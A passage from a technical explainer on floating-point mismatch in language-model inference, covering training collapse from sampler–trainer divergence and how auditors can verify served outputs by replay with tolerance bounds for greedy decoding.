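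A divergence of 0.001 is about a hundredth of what Chodavarapu and Xu found in their controlled test, but it can build up over a long answer. If it is an average per token in nats, it comes to about 4 nats over 4,096 tokens. The sampler would then typically assign a complete answer of that length about 60 times the probability the trainer assigns it.

Removing the mismatch kept training stable without any correction, which is good evidence that the mismatch contributed to the collapse. The spike in divergence came at about the same time as the collapse, so the unstable training may also have made the mismatch worse. The lab reports only one run of each kind, which is too few to estimate how often such a collapse would occur. The importance-weighted run also shows that training can stay stable despite a small mismatch if the method corrects for it.

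### Checking served text by recomputation

A customer or auditor who has the weights and a log of the text can use a replay to check whether a provider ran the model it claims to have run. The check has to allow for rounding differences. If the auditor generated the answer again and required the same words, many honest providers would fail; 166 of Lorup's 200 continuations would have failed this check. Requiring identical token probabilities would be even stricter, and would have rejected at least 94 percent of the reprocessed cases in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*.

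A better check reads the logged text and asks, at each position, whether the logged token is close enough to the top. The condition for a flip gives a tolerance for greedy decoding. Suppose no logit differs by more than ε between the provider's run, z, and the auditor's, z'. If the provider chose token v over some other token u, then

```
z'(v)  ≥  z(v) − ε  ≥  z(u) − ε  ≥  z'(u) − 2ε
```

An honest provider's token can therefore be at most 2ε below the auditor's top token. In the example above, "Monday" is only 0.01 below "Sunday" in the replay, so it would pass.

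This tolerance has to be fairly wide to avoid accusing honest providers. In Lorup's bfloat16 test, the largest logit difference right after the fixed text was 0.44 in the median case, which gives a tolerance of about 0.88. The top token is about 2.4 times as likely as a token 0.88 below it, so a dishonest provider could change many words and still pass. The auditor can detect more by checking many positions together. Under honest greedy decoding, most logged tokens should rank first, and the rest should usually have logits very close to the top one.

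The check becomes stricter if both sides use the same arithmetic. For exact replay, Du and colleagues recommend fixing the complete numerical setup or using a higher-precision reference throughout. Standard settings for reproducible results made their runs repeatable within each format but did not affect the differences between formats. They also tested a fix that takes less computation, repeating only the final matrix multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, and only at near ties. It raised the share of identical texts from 41 to 63 percent, still far too low for an exact check.

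Some serving methods already check their output by recomputation. The LLM-42 method from the previous section needs no tolerance, because it treats the result of its check as the correct output. Lorup describes another method, MarginGate, which rechecks only steps where the top token has a small lead and repairs the current token's cache entries if it finds a mismatch. Both methods are meant to make a server's output repeatable, not to prove to an outsider which model produced it.

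An auditor can't assume that a batch-invariant mode makes the tolerance zero. Lorup tried vLLM's mode with the standard Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which vLLM's documentation lists as tested. Running a prompt alone and then together with a copy of itself gave the same tokens for only 7 of 10 prompts, and the same token probabilities for only 6.
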